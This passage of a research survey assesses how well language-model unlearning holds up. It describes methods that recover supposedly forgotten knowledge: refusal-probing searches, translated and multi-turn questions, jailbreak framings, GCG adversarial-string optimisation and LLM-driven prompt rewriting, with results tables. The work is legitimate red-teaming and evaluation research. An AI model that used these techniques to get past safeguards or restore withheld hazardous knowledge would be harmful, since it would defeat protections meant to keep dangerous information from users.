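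3. It keeps a running estimate of how likely each name is to be a forgotten one, and of how informative each template is. A refusal raises the estimate for the name, and an ordinary answer lowers it. A template that draws refusals for many unrelated names loses weight.
4. It chooses later questions from these estimates, favouring promising names while still sometimes trying others. It then asks the leading candidates an equal number of questions to separate them.
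5. It puts the names it has identified into every template, asks those questions and keeps the ones that the model refuses most strongly.

Au and colleagues ran this on three models of seven or eight billion parameters, with three unlearning methods: NPO; DPO, a preference-training method; and LUNAR, which redirects activations towards those of a model declining to answer. The test sets were TOFU, which covers fictitious authors; PISTOL, whose facts link pairs of entities; and DUSK. The search found the forgotten name or pair in every run. The table gives the other results, averaged over models and methods.

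| Test set | Possible questions | Questions allowed | Random search found the target | Forgotten prompts recovered | Share of recovered prompts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 1,278 | 500 | 85% | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 18,216 | 1,000 | 30% | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 804,138 | 5,000 | 19% | 87% | 58% |

The search needed 2,488 questions on TOFU if it stopped as soon as one name was clearly ahead. Asking every possible question was feasible on PISTOL, but it found the right pair in only 89% of runs because the models also refused questions about related pairs.

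Standard forgetting scores did not reveal this problem. With NPO on PISTOL, the models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet the search reconstructed 96% of the forgotten prompts. It didn't recover the answers, so this failure differs from those in the previous section. A developer could make refusals vaguer or more frequent to hide the target, but Au and colleagues argue that random wording is unlikely to be enough and that broader refusal damages the model.

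The attack has an easier task in these experiments than it would in most deployments. The retained prompts come from the same test set as the forgotten ones, so they contain the right names and suitable templates. A language model judged the reconstructed prompts and counted one as a match if it had the same topic as a real prompt. When the developer had removed two names from the model, the search always ranked both above the others, but it sometimes reported the wrong number of names. For one pair of TOFU authors, it reported the right number in four of nine runs. The method also depends on visible refusals, so it might not work on an unlearned model that gives plausible wrong answers.

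Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, distinguish the provider, who has both the original and the unlearned model, from an outsider, who sees only the deployed model's replies. The provider can show users that the probabilities changed on the data they asked to delete. The paper also tests whether outsiders can tell deleted data from other data. On TOFU, four of eleven unlearning methods passed by preventing this, three passed in part and four failed. NPO passed, although Au and colleagues recovered most of its forgotten prompts. The two studies looked for different signals and tested different models, so the results could both be right, but passing a test against one text-only attacker doesn't guarantee passing against another.

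### Testing beyond the access an attacker would have

Researchers disagree about whether a model that people can reach only through an API should face tests that alter its activations or weights.

The main argument for letting the attacker tamper with the model is that prompts are a poor way to search for hidden knowledge, since failed prompts can't rule out a better one. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) proposes tampering as another way to look, and reports that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with that of held-out prompt attacks. Łucki and colleagues add that developers increasingly release capable models with open weights, where tampering is a realistic threat. Li, Han and colleagues argue more broadly that defences in critical applications should be tested against stronger threats than they will meet in deployment,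 so they reported gradient-based attacks even though their own testers had only a chat window.

A protection can be good enough for its purpose without surviving every attack. *BLADE* tests its method against API users who reword questions and search for jailbreaks, and the method does well. It does less well when an attacker fine-tunes the model on the original forget data, which the paper treats as a strictly stronger threat model. A company that keeps its weights private could reasonably object if the method were judged a failure because of that result. The attacker in that test also already has the forgotten material, and fine-tuning on it may re-teach the model. Shankar and colleagues also accept a lower standard when the only threat is someone prompting a model for copyrighted text, and consider suppressing the model's output sufficient in that case.

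The disagreement is partly about what the developer has claimed. An activation change that restores the knowledge refutes a claim that the knowledge is gone, even if no customer could make that change. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that API customers can't obtain the knowledge, but it makes that claim more fragile, because safety then depends on nobody finding a prompt that reaches knowledge known to be in the weights. This concern was justified for RMU, where the 53.9% came from a prefix that works as ordinary input, although finding it required gradients. It is sensible to run the stronger tests on API models too and report the results separately, as evidence about the weights rather than as a simulation of a customer's attack.

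### Claims that each kind of access supports

For each kind of probe, the next table gives the strongest claim a developer can make if such probes recover no more from the unlearned model than from a reference model.

| Access allowed in the test | Claim that a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Chat replies | The chat product does not give out the knowledge when people ask in the ways tested |
| Output probabilities and reply openings | API customers cannot get the answers from token probabilities or by starting the reply themselves, in the forms tested |
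| Gradients | An automated search of a stated length found no prompt that works |
| Reading activations | The tested classifiers cannot read the answers at the layers examined |
| Altering activations | The tested changes to the model's computation do not restore the answers |
| Changing weights | Pruning, or brief training on unrelated text, does not restore the answers |

Only the last two rows come close to testing removal, and even they cover only the changes the evaluator tried. An output filter alone could pass the chat test, so the survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) recommends that anyone who unlearns only through an API state whether they are claiming suppression during deployment, robust control over access or evidence of removal.

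How strong a claim a developer needs depends on the harm. Shankar and colleagues set their highest requirement for hazardous knowledge that attackers with access to the weights may try to recover. In that case, the model must be equivalent to one trained without the forget set. They found no method that reliably meets this requirement.

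## Rephrased, translated and multi-turn questions

Rewording a question, asking it in Turkish or replying "are you sure?" takes no skill, and users mostly do these things without trying to extract hidden knowledge. Unlearned models still fail such tests, because the developer wants to remove a fact but can only train the model on texts that express it.

### Why a fact can survive in other words

Suppose the forget set contains the question "Who wrote *The Shining*?" with the answer "Stephen King". Gradient ascent and NPO change the weights until those answer tokens become unlikely after that question. The forget loss is defined on the tokens rather than the fact, so training affects another question about King only to the extent that the model uses the same computation to answer it. The model probably uses most of that computation for a lightly reworded question, but it may use much less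 for a question in another script or one that describes the book without naming it.

The retain loss has the same limit, since it also covers only particular texts. Together, the two losses reward a model for treating one collection of text differently from another. The model can do this using any feature that separates the collections, such as a name or the layout of the question. A model that relies on such a feature will answer forget-set questions that lack it and fail on harmless questions that have it.

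In *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced both kinds of mistake with small changes to TOFU and WMDP. They assumed the weakest attacker they thought reasonable, a harmless user who asks coherent English questions on the benchmark's subject. They ruled out automated searches, strings of odd characters and access to the model's internals.

One test on TOFU put two questions into a single prompt, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should remember. A reference model invented an answer about the forgotten author and got the other author right. A model trained to prefer refusals replied only that it couldn't help. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forget-set prompts and corrupts them before the model processes them, answered both questions correctly in one example. More often, both methods refused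 the whole prompt, so their retain-set scores fell sharply even though they answered the same questions well when asked separately. Gradient ascent's retain-set scores held steady, but its answers were worse to begin with.

For WMDP, they altered the retain set by replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the unlearning texts. The original Zephyr generally scored higher than before, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. The RMU version lost nearly 30 points on college biology and 28 points across MMLU, which left it scoring close to chance.

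Some methods also relied on quirks of the benchmark. ECO's developers trained its classifier on benchmark questions, and the evaluation software puts a line naming the subject before each one. Many retain-set subjects have "college" in their names, while the WMDP subjects don't. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance. They also wrote a simple filter for TOFU that refuses whenever a prompt or reply contains a forgotten author's full name. It refused at least 99.7% of the forget-set questions and left every retain-set answer correct. It missed only one question, which gave just the author's surname.

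### Aliases and indirect questions

Evidence is mixed on whether surnames, nicknames and pen names defeat unlearning, although they are an obvious way past any method that depends on recognising its target. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) replaced the usual names of the unlearning targets in its questions with aliases that GPT-4 suggested and researchers checked by hand. Most of the methods it compared held up, though some of the aliases occasionally appeared in the unlearning documents, which may have helped.

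Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, tested aliases together with questions that reach a fact indirectly. They asked the original model about a person and converted its replies into three-part facts, such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). They then asked about each new name that came up and merged names for the same thing. This produced a graph of what the model knew before unlearning, and they turned paths through the graph into questions. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" uses one fact. "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" uses two, and asking who is married to that writer uses three. They sampled 100 questions of each kind and kept only those that the original model could answer.

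The table gives the accuracy of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the average accuracy of twelve unlearned versions, each produced with a different method or variant. The unlearning targets were celebrities.

| Question | Original model | Unlearned models |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 98.6% | 20.1% |
| Two facts | 97.2% | 27.0% |
| Two facts, with an alias | 97.4% | 29.4% |
| Three facts | 84.1% | 33.9% |

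As the questions get longer, the original model's accuracy falls and the unlearned models' accuracy rises. The unlearned models keep about a fifth of the original's accuracy on one-fact questions and about two-fifths on three-fact questions. Shah and colleagues found the same rise on two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2.

Aliases made much less difference. Replacing a name in the middle of the chain, such as the book's, with another name for the same thing raised accuracy by 2.4 points on average. Accuracy rose for all twelve methods, by 1.2 to 5.2 points, so the effect is probably real. But Shah and colleagues present aliases and indirect questions together as ways of recovering forgotten information, and their results support that claim mainly for indirect questions.

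To explain the result, Shah and colleagues used PatchScopes, which turns a model's activations into readable text, to see where the original model works out each answer. For a one-fact question, the author's name emerged in the middle layers. For a two-fact question, the book emerged in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. They suggest that unlearning mostly disrupts the route that direct questions take and leaves the longer one usable. This is plausible, but their analysis shows how the original model finds its answers, not which route unlearning damaged.

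Guessing could also account for part of the rise. The graphs include general relations such as where someone lives or what their job is, which are easier to guess than a spouse's name. If longer chains end in such answers more often, accuracy would rise without any retained knowledge. The unlearned models' TOFU scores rise similarly, from 20.6% to 33.7%, but the tables include no reference model's score for comparison.

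### Questions in another language

Most unlearning studies use English, although the models can answer in dozens of languages. To test whether forgetting carries over from one language to others, researchers usually fine-tune a model on new facts, so that they know which facts it learned and in which language.

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on news articles with invented details, written in one of nine languages: English, German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa or Armenian. The last four have much less training text available. Lu and Koehn then used gradient ascent and a retain loss to make the model unlearn the false details, and stopped early if its answers about the true news got more than 20% worse.

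When the false articles were in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers in every language tested. When the articles were in another language, English unlearning removed 90% of the false answers to English questions and 63% of those in the widely used languages. In the articles' own language, it stopped improving after removing 55%. It helped less in languages with little training text, and false answers to Armenian questions sometimes increased.

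Unlearning in the language of the articles removed 97% of the false answers in that language and 84% in languages with little training text, but false answers in English rose by 11%. Lu and Koehn trace the difference to the language in which the model replied before unlearning. When asked about the false details in a language with little training text, it often answered partly in the language of the articles, as if drawing on the original text. Questions in widely used languages more often got replies in English or in the language of the question.

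They also tried translating the forget set into twenty more languages, but false answers rose by 30% in English, 25% in the widely used languages and 117% in the others. The last figure may come from a low starting point. When the false articles were in Hausa, for example, the model gave false answers to at most 11 of the 100 questions in any other language, so only a few more would double the count. A forget set half in English and half in the articles' language removed nearly all the false answers in every language. Developers can use this remedy only if they know which language the facts came from, which an attacker doesn't need to know.

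*Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) concluded that existing unlearning methods did not transfer across languages at all. Later work found partial transfer that depends heavily on the language pair and on how the model learned the facts.

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into ten languages, including French, Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and trained Aya-Expanse 8B on all ten versions. They then unlearned two authors in one language at a time. The model's forgetting was mostly limited to the language used for unlearning, though some spread between close pairs such as English and French. Three methods, including NPO, produced similar patterns (correlations of 0.77 to 0.92), so the choice of languages seems to matter more than the choice of method. Similarity of syntax best predicted how much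 forgetting spread between languages. The model had learned each fact in ten languages, which may have given it ten partly separate ways to recall it.

A lack of transfer is hard to interpret if the unlearning was weak. In one set of runs, *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) taught a model the facts in several languages, then used gradient ascent to unlearn them only in English. Forget-set scores, which range from 0 to 1, stayed at 1.00 in Chinese and Korean and at 0.98 or above in German and Russian. But the English score fell only to between 0.87 and 0.92, so there was little forgetting to transfer.

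In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) also varied the teaching language. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about the TOFU authors in one language, unlearned 1% of them in the same language or another, and asked about them in each of five languages. A separate model judged whether the reply and the correct answer implied each other, which gave a score out of 100. The table shows results for questions asked in the teaching language. The last five columns give the change in score after unlearning in each language.

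| Taught and asked in | Score before | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points, but unlearning in Turkish lowered the English score by only 16 ± 13 points. English unlearning carried over well to German but hardly at all to Russian or Chinese. Turkish is unrelated to English but uses the same alphabet, while Russian is distantly related and uses a different one. In these results, script seems to matter more than language family, though five languages are too few to be sure. An attacker who knew a developer had unlearned in English would do best to ask in Chinese, provided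 the model had learned the fact from Chinese text.

Xiang and colleagues also tested the model in languages they hadn't taught the facts in, and those results are much harder to interpret. After learning the facts in English, the model scored 93 in English but only 15 in Russian and 10 in Turkish. Unlearning in English then lowered the English score by 90 points and the Russian score by 9. Transfer to Russian looks almost absent when the two drops are compared in points, but the Russian drop was 60% of the model's original score in that language.

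Neither reading is reliable. Each forget set has only 40 questions, so 9 points is fewer than four questions, and some of the original 15 may be lucky guesses. The low Russian score after unlearning can also look like successful forgetting when the model could barely answer in Russian before. Evaluators who test translated questions therefore need the original and reference models' scores in each language, and can judge transfer only in languages where the original model scored well. Farashah and colleagues largely avoided the problem by teaching the facts in all ten languages before unlearning.

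*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) attributes uneven forgetting to partial overlap between the weights that store the same fact for different languages, so removing it in one language can leave traces in another. Xiang and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning and found that the early and middle layers, where a multilingual model represents meaning in a form its languages share, had changed little. Most of the change was in the later layers, which turn that meaning into words. By shifting the activations along a single direction while the model ran, they recovered about half of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Google's Gemma2-9B, across languages. This suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, which would explain why a question in another language can still elicit it.

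*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also reports uneven transfer between languages, in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23. It found that transfer was one-directional and weakened across scripts, with a different pattern for each model. Whether limited transfer counts as a failure depends on the aim. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) points out that earlier studies didn't distinguish removing a fact in every language from removing it in only one. Hazardous knowledge clearly needs to be removed in every language, because an attacker can translate the question and the answer with free software.

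### Follow-up questions in the same conversation

Standard tests end after one answer, but a person who doubts the answer will usually say so. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) used gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to unlearn WMDP's biology material from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-beta, then had each model answer the multiple-choice questions twice.

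The multi-turn tests used three kinds of follow-up. The first asked the model to reconsider every answer, right or wrong. The second told the model when its answer was wrong. The third did the same but also barred the option it had chosen, leaving three. With the third kind, a model that guesses would get 25% of the questions right at first and a third of the rest on the second try, for a total of 50%. A raw score of 50% after this kind of feedback is therefore not evidence of knowledge. The table gives the results for Llama.

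| Model | First answer | After a request to reconsider | Second try at missed questions, first choice barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 48.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% | 60.3% |
| NPO with retain loss | 25.4% | 52.8% | 61.0% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 33% |

The gradient-ascent and NPO models at first seemed to lack the knowledge, but then got about two-thirds of the missed questions right, twice the rate for guessing. Asking a model to reconsider is the more realistic test, because the user needs no knowledge of biology. Telling a model that it is wrong requires a user who knows the answer or who says so regardless, and a chat user can't bar an option from the model's choices. The request to reconsider recovered between 16 and 27 points for the versions in the table. It had much less effect on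 Zephyr, where plain NPO stayed at 25% and NPO with a retain loss rose to 37%. Barring the first choice still raised them to 59% and 51%, well above the one-third expected from guessing.

Three of the unlearned versions scored exactly 24.90% in the first round, which suggests that unlearning hid the knowledge by making them pick the same letter every time. When that letter was barred, their ranking of the other three still reflected what they knew. The damage also extended well beyond biology. On MMLU, the gradient-ascent and NPO versions of Llama scored between 25% and 30%, compared with 57% for the original, so they could barely answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. A developer who checked MMLU would have rejected them. The recovery shows that the knowledge of biology survived, but it is weaker evidence about a version of NPO that left the model's general abilities intact.

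RMU was much steadier. It scored 36.8% on missed questions, only slightly above guessing, and 34.9% on Zephyr. When told its answer was wrong, the RMU version of Llama changed it only 18% of the time, compared with 99% for the NPO version. Pan and Wang suspect that RMU made the model rigid on the topic without removing the knowledge. There is good reason to agree, since Łucki and colleagues recovered nearly all of the biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed in Zephyr. Pan and Wang saw a similar effect when they raised the learning rate for gradient ascent and NPO. The models revealed less in the second round, but they also stopped changing their answers.

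In a separate test, Pan and Wang asked the model other questions before the test question and gave it the correct answer after each one. These earlier questions were about either WMDP biology or sociology, and were either multiple-choice or open. Recovery was smaller in this test. The accuracy of Llama unlearned with NPO and a penalty for drifting from the original model on retain-set text rose from 26% to 33% after multiple-choice biology questions, and by as much after multiple-choice sociology questions. Sociology answers can't teach biology, so the gain must come from knowledge the model already had or from practice at the format. The corresponding Zephyr model rose from 25% to 35% after multiple-choice biology questions but barely changed after the other conversations.

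Conversation also damaged the RMU models' general performance. After a few exchanges about WMDP biology, the RMU version of Llama fell from 55% to 23% on MMLU, below guessing, while the original model rose from 57% to 62%. Exchanges about sociology did not lower the score. Thaker and colleagues exposed the same weakness by placing one virus name among the answer options. Text that resembles the forget set disrupts the model's responses to whatever comes after it, including harmless questions. A student who discusses a virus and then asks for help with history homework could get worse answers.

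### Failure without an adversary

These failures count against even the weakest claim a developer could make, that a chat product doesn't give out the knowledge when people ask in ordinary ways. Someone who asks in Turkish because they speak Turkish, or who describes a book because they have forgotten its title, isn't attacking the model. The argument for average-case testing therefore doesn't excuse these failures, because it assumes that the average covers the questions users really ask, and a score from one English wording doesn't cover them.

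How serious a failure is still depends on how much knowledge is recovered. A 2.4-point gain from using an alias is a minor leak, but recovering everything by asking in Chinese after unlearning in English is a complete one. Thaker and colleagues suggest testing a method against stronger attackers once it has withstood changes this mild.

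## Jailbreak prompts and automated prompt search

Jailbreak prompts are a harder test than rewording or translation because they are designed to get past a restriction. People first wrote them to defeat refusal training. For example, putting a request inside a story can keep the model from treating it as one it should decline, so the model answers from knowledge it already had.

The same trick can work on an unlearned model if the unlearning only taught it to withhold answers to prompts it recognises, as refusal training does and NPO may. The model may then give its original answer to a question it doesn't recognise.

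A jailbreak prompt may stop a model from refusing, but if the knowledge is absent, the model can only guess or invent an answer. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) give an example from TOFU in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They asked an unlearned model what a fictitious author's parents did for a living, using a prompt that claimed an academic purpose. The model replied that the father was an architect and the mother a journalist, but the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. An evaluator testing unlearning therefore has to check that the answer is correct, whereas a jailbreak against refusal training has mostly succeeded once the model complies.

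A failed jailbreak can also mislead, because the model may still have the knowledge. RMU garbles the model's computation instead of teaching it to refuse, so a prompt designed to overcome a refusal may not work. GCG appeared to fail against RMU for this reason until Łucki and colleagues changed its search objective.

### Fixed prompts

The simplest probe is a prewritten template into which the evaluator inserts each question. The template may ask the model to play a character, claim special authority, or present the question as a passage to complete. The evaluator needs only a chat window, but the template works only if its author has guessed what the model responds to.

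RWKU, a benchmark in which models must forget real, well-known people, includes hand-designed adversarial questions. Yuan, Jin and colleagues used it in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (AAAI 2025) to test Llama-3-8B-Instruct after unlearning with NPO. They scored replies by ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. The unlearned model scored 39.0 on ordinary questions and 35.3 on adversarial ones, down from 70.3 and 74.7 before unlearning. An evaluator with only these prompts would have concluded that jailbreaks recover no more than ordinary questions do.

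Gupta and colleagues recovered much more knowledge with eight prompt framings, including role-play, claimed authority and text completion. They unlearned two TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with four methods, and used a second model to rewrite the prompts that failed. The average success rate ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the original model. Prompts that claimed authority succeeded 82.5% to 90% of the time, depending on the method, while multiple-choice prompts succeeded 45% to 70% of the time. All four unlearned models had forget quality above 0.75, far over the usual threshold of 0.05. The judge was lenient, so these success rates may be too high.

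### How GCG searches for a string

Automated search tries many prompts and keeps those that work best, instead of relying on a person to guess them. GCG, the best-known example, looks for a short string of tokens to append to a question, which need not make sense to a person. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG as an attack on refusal training.

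The search minimises a loss that measures how unlikely a chosen reply is:

loss = −log p(target reply | question + string)

Zou and colleagues optimised for only the opening of a compliant reply, in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. They reasoned that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. They included the restatement because a string optimised for agreement alone could make the model ignore the question and agree to something else.

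The difficulty is that tokens are discrete. An attacker can change a pixel in an image slightly, but can only swap one token for another. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million possible single swaps, and testing each one would mean running the model two million times for every step. GCG avoids this by repeating three operations:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each position. This estimates how much each possible replacement would lower the loss, and GCG keeps the k most promising replacements for each position.
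2. It draws a random batch from these candidates, each differing from the current string by one token.
3. It runs the model on every string in the batch and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

The third operation is needed because the gradient describes very small changes, and swapping a whole token is a large one. The gradient narrows the set of candidate swaps, and running the model gives their true loss. An older method, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way but chose in advance which position to change. On Vicuna, an open chat model, AutoPrompt produced the exact target text for 25% of the test cases, compared with 88% for GCG.

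GCG can also optimise one string for several questions by summing their gradients. It adds a new question once the string works on all the current ones. In 2023, strings optimised on small open models worked on some commercial chatbots, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude.

### The Dynamic Unlearning Attack

Agreement is a poor target for an attack on unlearning, since a model may agree to answer and then answer wrongly. Yuan and colleagues' Dynamic Unlearning Attack therefore targets the forgotten answer. It otherwise follows GCG, and optimises one string for many questions.

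Yuan and colleagues attacked ten versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained with NPO to forget a different person from RWKU, and varied what the attacker had access to. In the easiest setting, the attacker optimised an adversarial string on the test questions. In the next, the attacker knew only whom the model had forgotten and used other questions about that person, written by GPT-4. In the hardest, the attacker used questions about other people and five additional unlearned models. They ran each setting twice, calculating gradients once on the unlearned model and once on the original.

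The abstract states that the attack recovered unlearned knowledge "in 55.2% of the questions", even without access to the unlearned model, while the introduction gives 54%. Both figures are probably average scores rather than shares of questions, because the results are plotted as ROUGE-L recall, which gives partial credit. NPO models scored about 40 on RWKU without an attack, and the largest gain from the attack was 15.25 points, which fits a peak average of about 55. The original model scored 76.9, so the attack restored perhaps two-fifths of what NPO had removed, which is substantial but much less than the abstract suggests.

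Searching for prompts on the original model worked almost as well as searching on the unlearned one, and it worked better when the attacker had to use other questions about the same person. In practice, this is mostly a concern when a closely related model is open. Recovery was lower when the attacker lacked the test questions or the target, but still higher than with the fixed prompts.

In an example from the preprint version, *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024), the original model said that Stephen King's family settled in Durham, Maine, when he was 11. The unlearned model answered Stratford, Connecticut, and with a fixed prompt it answered Ohio. With the optimised string, it answered Durham. The same string also recovered the title of one of King's books, which makes it less likely that the string simply contained the answers.

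### Adversarial training against the attack

Yuan and colleagues then strengthened unlearning by training the model against attacks on its activations. They did not train against every successful prompt because each one takes a long search to find, and a prompt can affect the model's reply only through its activations. Their method, Latent Adversarial Unlearning, alternates between two steps. The first finds a small vector that, when added to the activations at one layer, makes the forgotten answer as likely as possible. The second updates the weights to make that answer unlikely even with the vector added. Activations are continuous, so ordinary gradient steps can find the vector quickly. Yuan and colleagues took six gradient steps at layer 4.

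They applied this to gradient ascent and NPO and called the resulting methods AdvGA and AdvNPO. The table gives ROUGE-L recall on RWKU for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Neighbouring facts are closely related facts that the model should keep.

| Model | Forget set | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 |
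| NPO with retain loss | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| AdvNPO with retain loss | 19.5 | 69.4 |

AdvNPO cut the forget-set score by more than half, with or without a retain loss, but the model also lost some neighbouring facts. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AdvGA lowered the forget-set score by about 42% and the neighbouring score by about 41% relative to gradient ascent, which looks more like general damage than better-targeted forgetting. The gains were smaller on MUSE, a benchmark that includes unlearning news articles. With a retain loss, AdvNPO lowered the score for knowledge of those articles from 54.8 to 43.1, compared with 63.9 before unlearning.

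These scores come from questions without an optimised string. When Yuan and colleagues repeated their attack using the test questions, it raised the scores of undefended models nearly twice as much as those of defended ones. The defended models also started from lower scores, but the defence did not stop the attack. Yuan and colleagues tested the defence only against the kind of attack that inspired it.

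It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the adversarial search. Adding a small random vector without any search already improved forgetting, and too many search steps made it worse.

### Search by rewriting

Gradient search needs access to a model's weights, and the strings it finds look like noise, so a provider could filter them out. In the third approach, one language model rewrites the question in ordinary words, and a judge scores how much of the answer each reply reveals. This approach needs only text replies for open-ended questions, but it also needs output probabilities for multiple-choice questions.

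*REBEL* runs this as an evolutionary search. It starts from the original question and stops as soon as one version succeeds:

1. A rewriting model, which sees the question, the correct answer and the current score, writes 1,500 versions.
2. The unlearned model answers each version, and the judge gives each reply a score from 0 to 1.
3. The search keeps the 20 best versions and asks for 80 rewrites of each.
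4. It repeats this for three more rounds with fewer survivors and fewer rewrites, for a total of up to 4,220 prompts per question.

The rewriting model's instructions are to try a new approach after a low score, keep the idea but rephrase it after a middling score, and only polish the wording after a high score. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the unlearned model assigns to the correct letter. The rewriting model also receives the probabilities of the wrong options, and the search succeeds once the correct letter has the highest probability.

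The tests put the 400 questions of the 10% TOFU task to a Llama model with one billion parameters, and 100 WMDP biology questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Among the unlearning methods, GradDiff combines gradient ascent with a retain loss. IDK-NLL and IDK-DPO train the model to say "I don't know", the first by ordinary training and the second by preference training. AltPO rewards plausible alternative answers, SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a version of its own output in which the tokens of the answer to be forgotten score lower. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the test found the answer. The middle column for each benchmark gives the results for one prompt and 1,000 random replies.

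| Method | TOFU, ordinary question | TOFU, 1,000 replies | TOFU, searched | WMDP, ordinary question | WMDP, 1,000 replies | WMDP, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% | 21% | 24% | 31% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% | – | – | – |
| IDK-DPO | 0% | 4.75% | 22% | 28% | 58% | 69% |
| IDK-NLL | 0.5% | 3.25% | 22% | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| AltPO | 1.5% | 13.25% | 30% | – | – | – |
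| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| UNDIAL | – | – | – | 26% | 51% | 85% |

Scores on ordinary questions poorly predicted how the methods ranked under search. NPO and SimNPO scored similarly on WMDP, at 25% and 22%, but the search found the answer to 60% of the questions with NPO and 33% with SimNPO. On TOFU, SimNPO did much worse than NPO.

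The WMDP percentages can't consist entirely of recovered knowledge. Pan and Wang measured 66.9% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP's biology questions, so a score of 93% from prompt search after unlearning is far above the model's original score. Some of the excess may be knowledge that ordinary questions don't elicit. But lucky guesses also accumulate over thousands of prompts, and a rewriting model with access to the correct letter can steer the target model towards it. The tables in *REBEL* don't include a reference model's score that would separate luck from knowledge.

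Open questions on TOFU are harder to answer correctly by luck, but it still happens. One asks where novels by an author called Rajeev Majumdar are usually set. The GradDiff model at first returned only line breaks, and under search it answered with a fictional South Asian country. The correct answer is South Asia, which a model could guess from the author's name.

### How hard the evaluator searches

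A weak search makes a model appear to have forgotten more than it has. With IDK-DPO on TOFU, an evaluator would have reported no remaining knowledge after asking each question once, 4.75% after drawing 1,000 replies to the same prompt, and 22% after running the full search. These results don't indicate that 22% is the maximum.

The search schedule also affects how much leakage is found. *REBEL* compared three schedules on 200 TOFU questions with SimNPO. One with many rewrites and few rounds recovered 47.5% of the answers, one with few rewrites and many rounds recovered 51%, and a compromise that used less compute recovered 42%. Most successes came in the first rounds, but using only the schedule with the least compute would still have understated leakage by 9 points relative to the best one.

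The comparison with random replies is also uneven, because the search could use up to 4,220 prompts while random sampling got at most 1,000 replies. Part of the search's advantage may come from the extra attempts, though for IDK-DPO and RMU the gap is probably too large for them to explain alone.

A claim that a model resisted automated search means little unless it is reported with the number of prompts or steps, the information available to the search, and the search's success on a model that certainly has the knowledge. For example, Gupta and colleagues report 87.5% success on the original model.

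### Errors by the judge

A lenient judge instead reports leakage where there is none. Early work on jailbreaks used a cruder test than a judge. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This rule would be useless for an unlearned model, since it would count wrong answers and gibberish as recovered knowledge.

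Language models that compare the reply with the correct answer do better, but they sometimes count wrong answers as leaks and miss correct ones. Gupta and colleagues counted any reply with a leakage score above 0.2 as a success. One of the researchers read ten replies without seeing their scores and agreed with seven of the verdicts. The reply about the architect and the journalist scored 0.739 and one that named the wrong genre for an author scored 0.213, so both counted as leaks. A third reply gave the correct answer but scored 0.190, just below the threshold. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate an error rate, but across all 1,280 replies, word overlap with the correct answers correlated closely with the judge's scores (0.924).

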